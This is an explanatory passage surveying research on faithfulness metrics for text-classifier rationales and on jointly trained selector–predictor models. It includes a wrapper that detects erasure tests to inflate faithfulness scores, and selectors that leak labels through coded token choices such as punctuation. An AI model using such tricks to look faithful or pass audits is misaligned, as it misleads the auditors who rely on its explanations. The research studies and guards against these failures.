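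The results also don't show directly that the remedy reduces the influence of the random seed. The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between seeds as well as between texts. For random search, partial-input training was followed by narrower intervals for comprehensiveness on all six datasets, but wider ones for sufficiency on five. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the influence is gone.

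Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. LIME, the best of the attribution methods, had worse sufficiency than random search in nine of ten comparisons, though it often had better comprehensiveness. LIME isn't necessarily worse than chance, because random search checks hundreds of candidates against the score itself, while LIME doesn't use the score. With a quarter of the budget for each rationale length, random search and parallel local search both had worse comprehensiveness than LIME on three of the six datasets for ordinary classifiers, and on four after partial-input training.

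Even when the shortened texts resemble the training data, a rationale can also score well without showing everything the model used. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so a search can return it as the rationale, although the model counted all the digits. De Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the search. Hase and colleagues reply that the search worked as specified, and that the fault lies in the score, which doesn't measure which digits the model used.

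### A wrapper that inflates the scores

Hsia and colleagues showed how far the scores can rise without any change to a classifier's predictions or rationales on whole texts. They put a wrapper around an existing classifier, containing a second network that recognises what kind of input has arrived. With two classes, this network distinguishes five cases: a whole text, a rationale for either class, and the remainder after removing a rationale for either class. The wrapper then responds as follows:

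- It passes whole texts to the original classifier and returns its answer.
- For a rationale that supports "negative", it gives "negative" a probability of 1.
- For the remainder of a text classified as negative, it gives "negative" a probability of 0.

The second network learns from whole training texts, their rationales and the remainders. It needs separate training for each attribution method, because each method leaves different words behind. The results for Movie Reviews are below, with the sign of sufficiency flipped so that lower is better. The classifier's F1 was 92.4 throughout.

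| Rationale from | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapper | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Sufficiency improved little for the real attribution methods because the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationale. Comprehensiveness had much more room to rise. With the wrapper, even random words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for LIME on the original classifier. The paper prints the same figures for random words on Movie Reviews and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error. But 0.65 is higher than any method's comprehensiveness without the wrapper on either dataset, so the comparison holds whichever dataset the figures belong to.

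Nobody trains an ordinary classifier to recognise erasure tests, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated. One could even defend the wrapper's scores with Hase and colleagues' argument about causes, since the wrapper is a different system from the classifier inside it, and removing the rationale does change the wrapper's output. But the output changes because the wrapper detects that words are missing, not because it has lost evidence about the film.

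The experiment proves that behaviour on whole texts doesn't determine the scores. Two systems can agree on every whole review and still have comprehensiveness scores of 0.18 and 0.89. An ordinary classifier also produces outputs for shortened texts, and nothing in its training ensures that those outputs change in the way the test assumes. The changes after partial-input training suggest that this matters even when nobody is trying to deceive.

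A developer might inflate the scores deliberately if they gain from high ones, for example at a company that has to show that its explanations are faithful. Training the model on partial inputs wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could add the wrapper afterwards. Hsia and colleagues also inflated the scores of EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator trained on masked texts. They conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks, because researchers can improve them without producing better explanations.

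### Which model does the remedy test?

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the supposedly important features from the training data too, then retraining the model. If its performance falls, the features mattered. The new model has been trained on text with gaps, but Hsia and colleagues object that it is no longer the model that needed explaining. It can also learn to use evidence that the original model ignored. If "dull" is removed from every review, the new model may learn to rely on "tedious" and do just as well, even if the original relied on "dull".

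Partial-input training avoids this mismatch only if the developer deploys the classifier trained this way. If a different classifier is already in use, the training produces another substitute for it. *ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty, makes the same point about F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes a model on altered inputs before testing it. They argue that F-Fidelity shows whether a model would be faithful if it understood such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know about the deployed model. Their own test leaves the model unchanged, but its results depend on how it removes words.

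Another difficulty is that the shortened copies keep their original labels even when erasure changes the meaning. If "The film is not bad" loses "not", the copy is still labelled "positive". Hase and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an ideal model would learn to allow for the missing words. Given MASK before "bad", it would lower its confidence because the hidden word might have been "not". That defence works less well for deletion, which leaves no sign of a gap. "The film is bad" then looks like a complete review with the wrong label, and the classifier may learn to give "bad" less weight in whole reviews too.

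Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, prepare the model for erasure during training. They leave half of each training batch whole and mask the other half, choosing a different share of tokens to mask, between 0% and 100%, for each text. Hase and colleagues used only four settings, none of which kept more than 50% of the text, whereas comprehensiveness tests often keep 80% or more. Covering the full range should therefore suit both comprehensiveness and sufficiency better.

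Madsen and colleagues trained RoBERTa in this way on 16 datasets. Average performance on whole texts did not fall, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two artificial datasets. They also tested the models on completely masked texts, which reveal only their length. A model should do at least as well on these as it would by always predicting the most common class. Models with masked training reached that level, but ordinary classifiers did worse.

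They also used a statistical test that compares the network's internal activity on the test texts with its activity on randomly masked texts. Only masked training consistently kept the test texts within the normal range. Such a test can detect strange inputs but can't show that it has found them all, and its results did not always match the performance results. On one artificial dataset, it flagged completely masked texts as unfamiliar although the model handled them well.

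To compare attribution methods, Madsen and colleagues masked the top-ranked 10% of tokens, recalculated the importance scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. Recalculating matters when a text repeats its evidence, since "tedious" may become important only once "dull" is masked. They measured how much faster performance fell than with random masking. In these results for SST-2, higher values are better and negative values are worse than random. The second column uses only the size of each token's score, and the third also uses its sign, which separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

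| Method | Size only | Size and sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 7.1 | −3.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.7 | 31.8 |
| Occlusion | 16.6 | 51.6 |
| Beam search | – | 56.4 |

Occlusion and beam search, which mask tokens as the test does, did best. Using the sign of the attribution scores made more difference than choosing between occlusion and Integrated Gradients. A signed method removes only evidence for the correct class, which can push the model towards the wrong class. The model's performance then falls below its level on completely masked texts.

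Madsen and colleagues believe masked training also makes the attribution methods more faithful. They could not check this by comparing the same methods on ordinary classifiers because, by their own argument, the test is invalid there. The approach also relies on models that already have a MASK token, which most generative language models don't. For those models, they suggest stating in the prompt that some of the text is redacted, but they leave this to future work.

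Some researchers now include familiarity with masked text in the definition of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires an attribution's scores to predict the effects of a specified set of changes to the input, and requires those changes to be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked text. Under this definition, no erasure score can show that a rationale is faithful to a classifier trained only on whole texts. This is stricter than Hase and colleagues' view of causes, because the removal may still have changed the output exactly as the attribution predicted.

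### Training on the scores themselves

Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*, go further and make comprehensiveness and sufficiency part of the training objective:

total loss = label loss + α × faithfulness loss + β × plausibility loss

The plausibility loss rewards agreement with human highlights, and α and β set the weight of each aim. The faithfulness loss has one part for each erasure score. The comprehensiveness part is the classifier's loss on the full text minus its loss on the text without the rationale. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.90 for the full text and 0.35 without the rationale. The losses are 0.11 and 1.05, and the difference is −0.94. Training pushes this difference further below zero, down to a set limit. The sufficiency part rewards a low loss on the rationale alone.

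Rationales can come from an attribution method or from a second network that scores the tokens. If that network is separate from the classifier, it learns only from human highlights, and the faithfulness loss changes only the classifier. The classifier therefore learns to depend on the highlighted words, rather than the highlights changing to fit the classifier. This is legitimate if the classifier really does depend on those words.

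Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers with rationales that there was no reason to consider faithful, including random words and the reverse of the human highlights. The table shows some of their SST results, averaged over three seeds.

| Classifier's training | Rationale from | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
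| With faithfulness loss | Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |
| With faithfulness loss | Human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| With faithfulness loss | Reverse of human highlights | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| With faithfulness loss | Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| With both losses | Separate scoring network | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |

The methods with some connection to the classifier or to human highlights did best overall, so the choice of words still mattered after this training. But random words had higher comprehensiveness on a classifier trained this way than Integrated Gradients had on an ordinary one, and so did the words that people had left unmarked. The classifier couldn't have learned which random words would form the rationale of a new text. Presumably it had become less confident whenever words were missing, which would also explain why random words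 had poor sufficiency.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When the two networks shared most of their layers and the faithfulness loss covered only comprehensiveness, that score rose to 0.350, but sufficiency was 0.310, worse than for Integrated Gradients on the ordinary classifier. Training on both scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.302 and a sufficiency of 0.113. Including sufficiency in the loss therefore helps keep a classifier from losing confidence on every partial text.

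Chan and colleagues then applied the SST classifiers to tasks they hadn't been trained on. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the classifier with a separate scoring network detected hate speech poorly, with an F1 of about 10%. Its rationales still scored better than those from Integrated Gradients on the ordinary classifier, with a comprehensiveness of 0.167 against 0.135 and a sufficiency of 0.115 against 0.245. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks even when accuracy doesn't. This is possible, since a rationale can be faithful to a classifier that is usually wrong. But the scores would be the same if the classifier had learned a general way of responding to partial texts, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

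## How are a selector and a predictor trained together?

The predictor in a select-then-predict model learns from rationales from the start, so the shortened texts resemble its training data. The selector is harder to train because most datasets contain texts and labels but no highlights. It has to learn which words to keep based on how well the predictor does with them.

### The objective

Lei and colleagues trained their model to predict beer review ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The selector reads the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw for each word then turns these probabilities into a mask, and the predictor predicts the rating from the kept words.

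Let x be the review, y its true rating, z the mask and f(z, x) the predictor's output. The cost of a mask is:

cost(z) = (f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the predicted rating. The second is a penalty for every kept word. The third is a penalty for every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours phrases over scattered words. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the expected cost, which is the average over all masks that the selector might draw, weighted by their probabilities:

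minimise Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E[cost(z)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

In practice, training rewards rationales that are sufficient for the correct answer, because the squared error compares the predictor's output with the true rating. Lei and colleagues define sufficiency by the full-text prediction, but the predictor never receives a full text.

### Why sampling blocks the gradient

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. Suppose the selector keeps the word "stale" with a probability of 0.50, so the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if the number is below 0.50. If the number is 0.30, raising the probability to 0.51 changes neither the mask nor the loss. The gradient is therefore zero, and the selector learns nothing. The predictor doesn't have this problem, because its output varies smoothly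 with its parameters once the mask is fixed.

Computing the expected cost exactly would avoid the random draw, but it would require summing over all 2ⁿ possible masks of an n-word text. The average beer review has 145 words and therefore more than 10⁴³ masks.

Lei and colleagues instead use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient from a few sampled masks. If θ stands for the selector's parameters, then:

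∂E[cost(z)] / ∂θ = E[cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ]

This holds because the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p. The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a sample can approximate it. It requires the derivative of the mask's probability, which is smooth, but not the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask.

### One update on four words

Suppose a review consists of the words "dark colour, stale smell", and its smell rating is 0.2, or one star out of five. The selector gives every word a probability of 0.5. In this example, λ₁ is 0.01 and λ₂ is 0.02, much larger than in the beer experiments so that the penalties are visible. The selector draws two masks:

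| Mask | Kept words | Predicted rating | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | "stale smell" | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 0 0 1 | "dark smell" | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The selector computes a score for each word and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. The derivative of log p with respect to a word's score is then z − p, which is 0.5 for a kept word and −0.5 for a dropped one. Multiplying by the cost gives each mask's estimate of the gradient:

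| Word | First mask | Second mask | Average | Average with a baseline of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dark | −0.025 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| colour | −0.025 | −0.155 | −0.090 | 0 |
| stale | 0.025 | −0.155 | −0.065 | −0.065 |
| smell | 0.025 | 0.155 | 0.090 | 0 |

Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. With a step size of 1, the probability of keeping "stale" rises from 0.50 to 0.516 and that of "dark" falls to 0.484, as they should. But the probability for "colour" rises to 0.522 only because the bad mask happened to omit it, and that for "smell" falls to 0.478 because the mask happened to include it.

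The estimate is noisy because each mask has a single loss, which doesn't show which of its words were responsible. The errors cancel out over many draws, but any one update depends heavily on which masks were drawn. If the selector had drawn only the first mask, the update would even have made it less likely to keep "stale", because every loss is positive and a positive loss makes the selector less likely to keep the words that the mask kept.

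A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average of recent costs, from each cost. The last column shows the effect of a baseline of 0.18. The two irrelevant changes cancel in this example, but they would not cancel as fully with other masks.

Long texts make the problem worse because a few samples cover a tiny fraction of the possible masks. The predictor is also changing, so the same mask can produce a different loss later in training. Lei and colleagues found that their rationales were poor early in training and improved only after a period of exploration.

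### HardKuma

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with one that can also produce values between 0 and 1. They named the distribution HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution on which they based it. The selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, for each word, and the draw has three steps:

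1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a), which also lies between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the range slightly at both ends, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, by computing t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
3. Replace any negative value with 0 and any value above 1 with 1.

If a and b are both 0.5, a u of 0.1 gives t = −0.06, which becomes 0, so the predictor doesn't receive the word. A u of 0.9 gives 1.08, which becomes 1. A u of 0.5 gives 0.575, so the predictor receives the word's vector at 57.5% of its normal size. With these settings, about 16% of draws are exactly 0 and 21% are exactly 1.

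For the same u, a small change in a or b slightly shifts a draw between 0 and 1, which slightly changes the loss. Ordinary gradients from the prediction can therefore reach the selector through these draws, but not through draws of exactly 0 or 1.

HardKuma also makes it easier to control the length of the rationale. With Lei and colleagues' penalty, one has to try several values of λ₁ and see how much text each one keeps. The probability that a HardKuma value is exactly 0 has a simple formula, so Bastings and colleagues can calculate the expected share of kept words and set a target for it:

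minimise over both networks, maximise over λ: prediction loss + λ × (expected share kept − target share)

If the selector keeps too much text, λ grows and makes length more expensive. If it keeps too little, λ shrinks.

After training, the selector gives each word its most likely outcome instead of drawing one at random. That outcome can be 0, 1 or a value in between, so some words in a rationale may reach the predictor at reduced strength, which a plain highlight doesn't show.

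### The information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive the length limit from information theory. An information bottleneck is a compressed version of an input that retains as little as possible about the input but as much as possible about the label. If X is the input, Y the label and Z the compressed version, the aim is to minimise:

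I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and β sets the balance. Neither term is practical to compute, so Paranjape and colleagues minimise an approximation:

prediction loss + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

Here pⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, π is the target share of sentences, and KL measures how far pⱼ is from π. With a target of 0.2, the penalty is zero for a probability of 0.2, 0.18 for 0.01 and 1.15 for 0.9. A high probability of keeping a sentence therefore adds a large penalty, and is worthwhile only if the sentence improves the prediction enough to outweigh it.

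This penalty alone doesn't guarantee a short rationale. Paranjape and colleagues point out that a mask that keeps everything contains no information about the text, even though it makes the whole text the rationale. They avoid this by keeping π below 0.5.

They found REINFORCE unstable and used Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no draw. After training, the model keeps the sentences with the highest probabilities until it reaches the target share. The table shows results on five ERASER datasets. The last two columns show how much the model's rationales and a "rationale" containing the whole text each overlap with human highlights.

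| Dataset | Target share | Classification F1, full text | Classification F1, rationale | Token F1, rationale | Token F1, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | 42.7 | 33.7 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | 27.5 | 35.1 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | 6.9 | 6.4 |

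The bottleneck did better on both measures than a length penalty with the same target on every dataset, and it came closer to that target. On BoolQ, the selector kept an average of 22% of sentences with the bottleneck, compared with 4% with the length penalty. But on MultiRC and Movie Reviews, highlighting the entire text would have matched people's highlights better than the learned rationales did. When a quarter of the training texts had human highlights, classification F1 came within a point of the full-text model's on FEVER and MultiRC.

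### Structured selection

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, avoid random draws altogether. Their selector gives each word a score s, and an optimisation step finds the best mask within a budget:

maximise Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ + Σᵢ rᵢzᵢzᵢ₊₁, keeping at most B% of the words

The second sum adds a bonus r for each pair of neighbouring words kept. Suppose the words in "very smooth but flat" have scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6, and the budget allows two words. Without a bonus, the best choice is "smooth" and "flat", with a total of 1.5. With a bonus of 0.2, the best choice becomes "very smooth", with a total of 1.6.

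A strict choice like this would block gradients just as a random draw does. SPECTRA therefore allows fractional values and subtracts half the sum of their squares from the total. The solution then varies continuously with the scores, and many of its values are still exactly zero. The extra computation slows training. On IMDb, one pass through the training data took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma or REINFORCE.

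### Why beer reviews became the usual test

The reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users give each beer an overall rating and separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. In 994 of the collection's about 1.58 million reviews, annotators marked which aspect each sentence describes. Researchers can therefore check whether a rationale for the smell rating comes from a sentence about smell, which leaves less room for disagreement than asking people which words matter.

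People who like a beer tend to like everything about it, so the ratings are strongly correlated. The average correlation between two ratings is 63.5%, and the correlation between taste and the overall rating is 79.1%. A model can therefore predict the smell rating fairly well from a sentence about taste. This makes the reviews a demanding test, since we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model used the right sentences.

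Lei and colleagues considered the aspect ratings too strongly correlated for training. For each aspect, they predicted the rating from the other four and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, such as those of a beer that looked good but smelled bad. This left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall rating was still above 50%.

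The table shows precision, the percentage of selected words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect. The selectors kept 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, highest-weighted words or word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
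| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

These figures are impressive for models trained without highlights. But precision doesn't fall when a rationale leaves out evidence. The annotators also marked sentences by topic, not by whether they explain the beer's rating, so a rationale consisting only of "the aroma is" would have perfect precision for smell.

The predicted ratings were also fairly accurate. Lei and colleagues' predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0087 with the full text, a typical error of roughly half a star, and the joint model came close to this using a small share of the words. Bastings and colleagues found that HardKuma had a lower error than the 2016 design when both kept little text, but that using the full text still gave the lowest error.

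Researchers kept using the same test. *You Only Forward Once* (2023) compares its rationales for palate with those of three other models, including the 2016 design.

### How stable are the results?

Guerreiro and Martins trained each kind of model from five random seeds. They used appearance ratings in beer reviews and location ratings in hotel reviews, both with human highlights. They had to fix the rationale's length after training for the REINFORCE model, because the model tended to select either everything or nothing. The table shows averages, with the lowest and highest token F1 in brackets.

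| Method | Beer: squared error | Beer: token F1 | Hotels: classification F1 | Hotels: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, unbroken span | 0.020 | 0.35 (0.18–0.42) | 0.62 | 0.14 (0.12–0.15) |
| HardKuma | 0.019 | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) | 0.90 | 0.52 (0.37–0.57) |
| SPECTRA | 0.017 | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) | 0.91 | 0.37 (0.34–0.40) |
| Full text | 0.019 | – | 0.87 | – |

SPECTRA was the most consistent on beer reviews, but HardKuma matched human rationales better on hotel reviews. Adding a baseline to REINFORCE did not reliably help, and with unbroken spans it lowered classification F1 on hotel reviews to 0.55.

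HardKuma's results on the beer data ranged from excellent to useless across five runs. In at least one run, the selector kept almost no words, and none overlapped with the highlights. Yet the highest squared error in any run was 0.020, only slightly above the 0.019 with the full text. Some of the paper's HardKuma figures are misprinted, but if the ones here are right, a low error on this version of the beer data is little evidence that the rationale was informative.

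Short rationales can work very well on film reviews. With a budget of 2% of each IMDb review, a single SPECTRA model had an F1 of 0.891, compared with 0.90 for the full text. A model can discard less of a shorter text. On SST sentences, which are sorted into five classes of sentiment, HardKuma kept about 40% of the words and was 45.8% accurate, compared with 42.2% for the 2016 design and 47.4% for the full text. Most of the words HardKuma dropped were neutral.

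### The common criterion

These methods differ in how they obtain gradients and limit length, but they share an aim, often called the maximum mutual information criterion:

maximise I(Y; Z), keeping at most k words in Z

The mutual information between the rationale Z and the correct label Y is H(Y) − H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about the label before reading the rationale minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all reviews are positive, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If every rationale then makes one class 90% likely, about 0.47 bits remain, so the rationales provide about 0.53 bits of information on the label.

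A classifier's usual training loss can't, on average, fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains once the rationale is known. Lowering the loss therefore raises the minimum amount of information about the label that the rationale must carry. A weak predictor may still miss information in the rationale, in which case the selector learns to choose words that this predictor can use.

The criterion depends on the correct label, not on how the model reaches its decision. A score such as "3/10" in a film review is therefore an ideal rationale if it reveals the review's label, and so is a sentence about taste if it reveals the smell rating. Nothing in the objective required rationales to come from the right sentences, so Lei and colleagues changed the training data to achieve this.

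The criterion also doesn't distinguish between equally informative rationales. *What made you do this?* (2018) presents a beer review with three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough for the same positive prediction about aroma. A selector trained on the criterion could select any of them, and the choice may depend on the penalties or the random seed.

The criterion also doesn't restrict how the selector uses the rest of the text. It rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label, so the selector can determine the label itself and encode it in its choice of words.

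## Why do jointly trained selectors and predictors go wrong?

A jointly trained model can reach a low loss with a useless rationale. In degeneration, the predictor adapts to the selector's poor early selections, and training then reinforces them. In label leakage, the selector predicts the label and encodes it in which words it keeps. A model can also select text that merely correlates with the label, such as a sentence about taste when the label concerns smell. Several papers call label leakage "degeneration".

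### Degeneration

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call degeneration "interlocking". They illustrate it with a text of two sentences, of which the selector keeps one. The first sentence reveals more about the label, but the selector happens to start by keeping the second, and the predictor learns to classify from that sentence alone. The losses in their example are:

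| | Predictor adapted to the first sentence | Predictor adapted to the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps the first sentence | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps the second sentence | 20 | 2 |

The model starts with a loss of 2 and could reach 1. But if only the selector changes, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor changes, it rises to 20.

Changing the selector gradually doesn't help either. If the selector keeps the first sentence with probability p, the expected loss is 20 − 19p for a predictor adapted to that sentence and 2 + 8p for one adapted to the other. The lower of the two values rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. So if the predictor keeps adapting, training that starts with p below 2/3 ends at the worse sentence. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss always has this concave, hill-like shape when the predictor adapts fully to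 the selector, so its low points are at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice.

A predictor that receives both sentences, weighted by attention, can learn from both. Under certain assumptions, its loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But unselected words can then influence the prediction. The A2R model therefore has two predictors, one that receives the attention-weighted text and one that receives only the selected text. The first predictor guides the selector, and training penalizes disagreement between the two predictors. After training, A2R keeps only the second predictor.

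Yu and colleagues then deliberately caused degeneration in beer reviews. In one test, they first trained the predictor for 10 to 20 passes on only the opening sentence of each review, which is usually about appearance, although the labels concerned aroma or palate. In another, they put a comma or full stop before the opening sentence, choosing the mark to match the label in 70% to 80% of reviews. The table compares A2R with the 2016 design by Lei and colleagues, with all figures in percentages.

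| Test | 2016 design: opening sentence selected | 2016 design: accuracy | 2016 design: token F1 | A2R: opening sentence selected | A2R: accuracy | A2R: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 20 early passes | 80.5 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 early passes | 63.9 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| Palate, 20 early passes | 100 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 97.0 | 76.7 | 0.6 |
| Palate, punctuation matching 75% of labels | 100 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 22.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 |

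Accuracy does not reliably reveal this failure. The 2016 design still predicted palate correctly in at least 75% of reviews when it always selected the wrong sentence. A2R usually recovered, but on palate it did not recover after 20 early training passes. A version guided by attention alone failed in the same way, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover.

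On unaltered beer reviews, A2R's token F1 was 70.0 for aroma and 58.0 for palate, compared with 65.9 and 51.0 for the 2016 design. The two were almost equal for appearance, which fits the theory because the researchers saw no severe degeneration on that aspect. For aroma and palate, the 2016 design selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during its first seven passes.

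*FR* (2022) addresses the same failure by making the selector and predictor share an encoder. The shared encoder also processes the full text, so the predictor should be less likely to overfit to uninformative selections. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compared FR with the 2016 design on three beer aspects and three rationale lengths. FR's token F1 was higher in seven of the nine comparisons, but on palate it was 7.1 points lower when the models kept about 20% of the text. The 2025 paper also mentions a 2023 method that gives the selector and predictor different learning rates, presumably to keep the predictor from adapting too quickly to early selections.

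*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes joint training as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the selector needs guidance from a good predictor and the predictor needs good selections. Its solution is to train a small model to follow a larger model's rationales. In one example, the small model misclassified a review because of negative remarks about a film's television adaptation, but classified it correctly after learning from the larger model's rationales. The small model could presumably also learn the larger model's mistakes.

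### Label leakage

Suppose half of all beer reviews are positive, and every review contains both a full stop and a comma. The selector reads the whole review and determines its class. It then keeps one full stop if the review is positive and one comma if it is negative, and the predictor learns which class each mark stands for.

Before selection, knowing that a review contains a full stop leaves the probability of "positive" at 0.5, so the mutual information is 0 bits. If the selector classifies every review correctly, then after selection every full stop comes from a positive review and every comma from a negative one. The rationale now carries the full 1 bit of information about the label, and the predictor is 100% accurate from a single token. No rationale could score higher on the maximum mutual information criterion, even though this one gives the predictor no evidence about the beer.

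*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives another example of a code, in which the selector keeps the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. The paper also reports a possible case in a real model of the 2016 design, which tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color", to predict ratings for appearance. The model was 76.4% accurate, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that saw the full text. The paper suggests that the selector used some colours to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". But reviewers may prefer some colours, in which case the words are real evidence.

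The paper's remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from the discarded words. The selector pays a penalty unless this network does clearly worse than the ordinary predictor:

penalty = max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

Lₚ is the ordinary predictor's loss, L꜀ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the required margin. With the punctuation code, both losses are close to 0 because the discarded words still contain all the evidence. If h is 0.5, the penalty is also about 0.5. If the selector keeps the evidence, the complement predictor can do no better than chance, its loss rises to about 0.69, and the penalty disappears. The penalty therefore makes comprehensiveness, as the paper defines it for the correct label, part of the training objective.

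The second proposal in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* is an introspective selector, which chooses words using a label that a classifier has predicted from the full text. This should help the selector find words that support the right label, but it makes leakage easier because the selector has an explicit label to encode. The table shows results for appearance ratings, first on full reviews with 10% of the words kept, then on passages about appearance with about eight words kept.

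| Selector | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision | Passages: accuracy from rationale | Passages: accuracy from discarded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| 2016 design | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Introspective with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

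The introspective selector without a complement predictor shows the pattern expected from leakage. On the passages, its rationales gave almost the same accuracy as the full text (87.1%), but the discarded words were nearly as good. Adding the complement predictor lowered accuracy on the discarded words to 73.6%. That is still far above the 51.3% that the complement predictor reached when nothing was left over, so considerable evidence remained outside the rationale, possibly because eight words were too few to hold it all.

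Two people also tried to guess the sentiment of reviews with the rationales hidden. They were right 63.5% of the time for the 2016 design and 58.0% for the introspective model with a complement predictor. The second model therefore left less evidence in the remaining text that a person could use.

A complement predictor penalises the selector for leaving evidence behind, but it doesn't stop the selector from signalling the label through extra tokens. A selector could keep every relevant phrase and add a full stop only when the review is positive. It is also uncertain whether the complement predictor improves overlap with human rationales. When Yu and colleagues retested the three-network approach on beer reviews, its token F1 for appearance was 68.2, compared with 72.8 for the 2016 design, and the differences on aroma and palate were below one point.

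Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, discourage punctuation codes in a different way. For the class "positive", one selector chooses words from positive reviews and another from negative reviews. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell their rationales apart. Training rewards the first selector when the discriminator succeeds and the second when it fails. The class "negative" has a corresponding set of networks.

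If the first selector chooses full stops, the second can choose full stops from negative reviews, and the discriminator can only guess. The word "excellent" is a much better choice if it appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, because the second selector can rarely find it in a negative review. Chang and colleagues prove that choosing words indicative of the class is the best strategy, but only for a simplified case in which words occur independently and their order doesn't matter.

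Their method had a higher token F1 than the 2016 design on appearance (59.9 against 56.2) and palate (50.9 against 47.5), but a much lower one on aroma (40.1 against 57.3). They suggest that the highlighted passages about aroma often contain both praise and criticism, while their method selects evidence for one class at a time. If so, the low aroma score is partly due to a mismatch with the highlights rather than a failure to find evidence.

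### Words that merely correlate with the label

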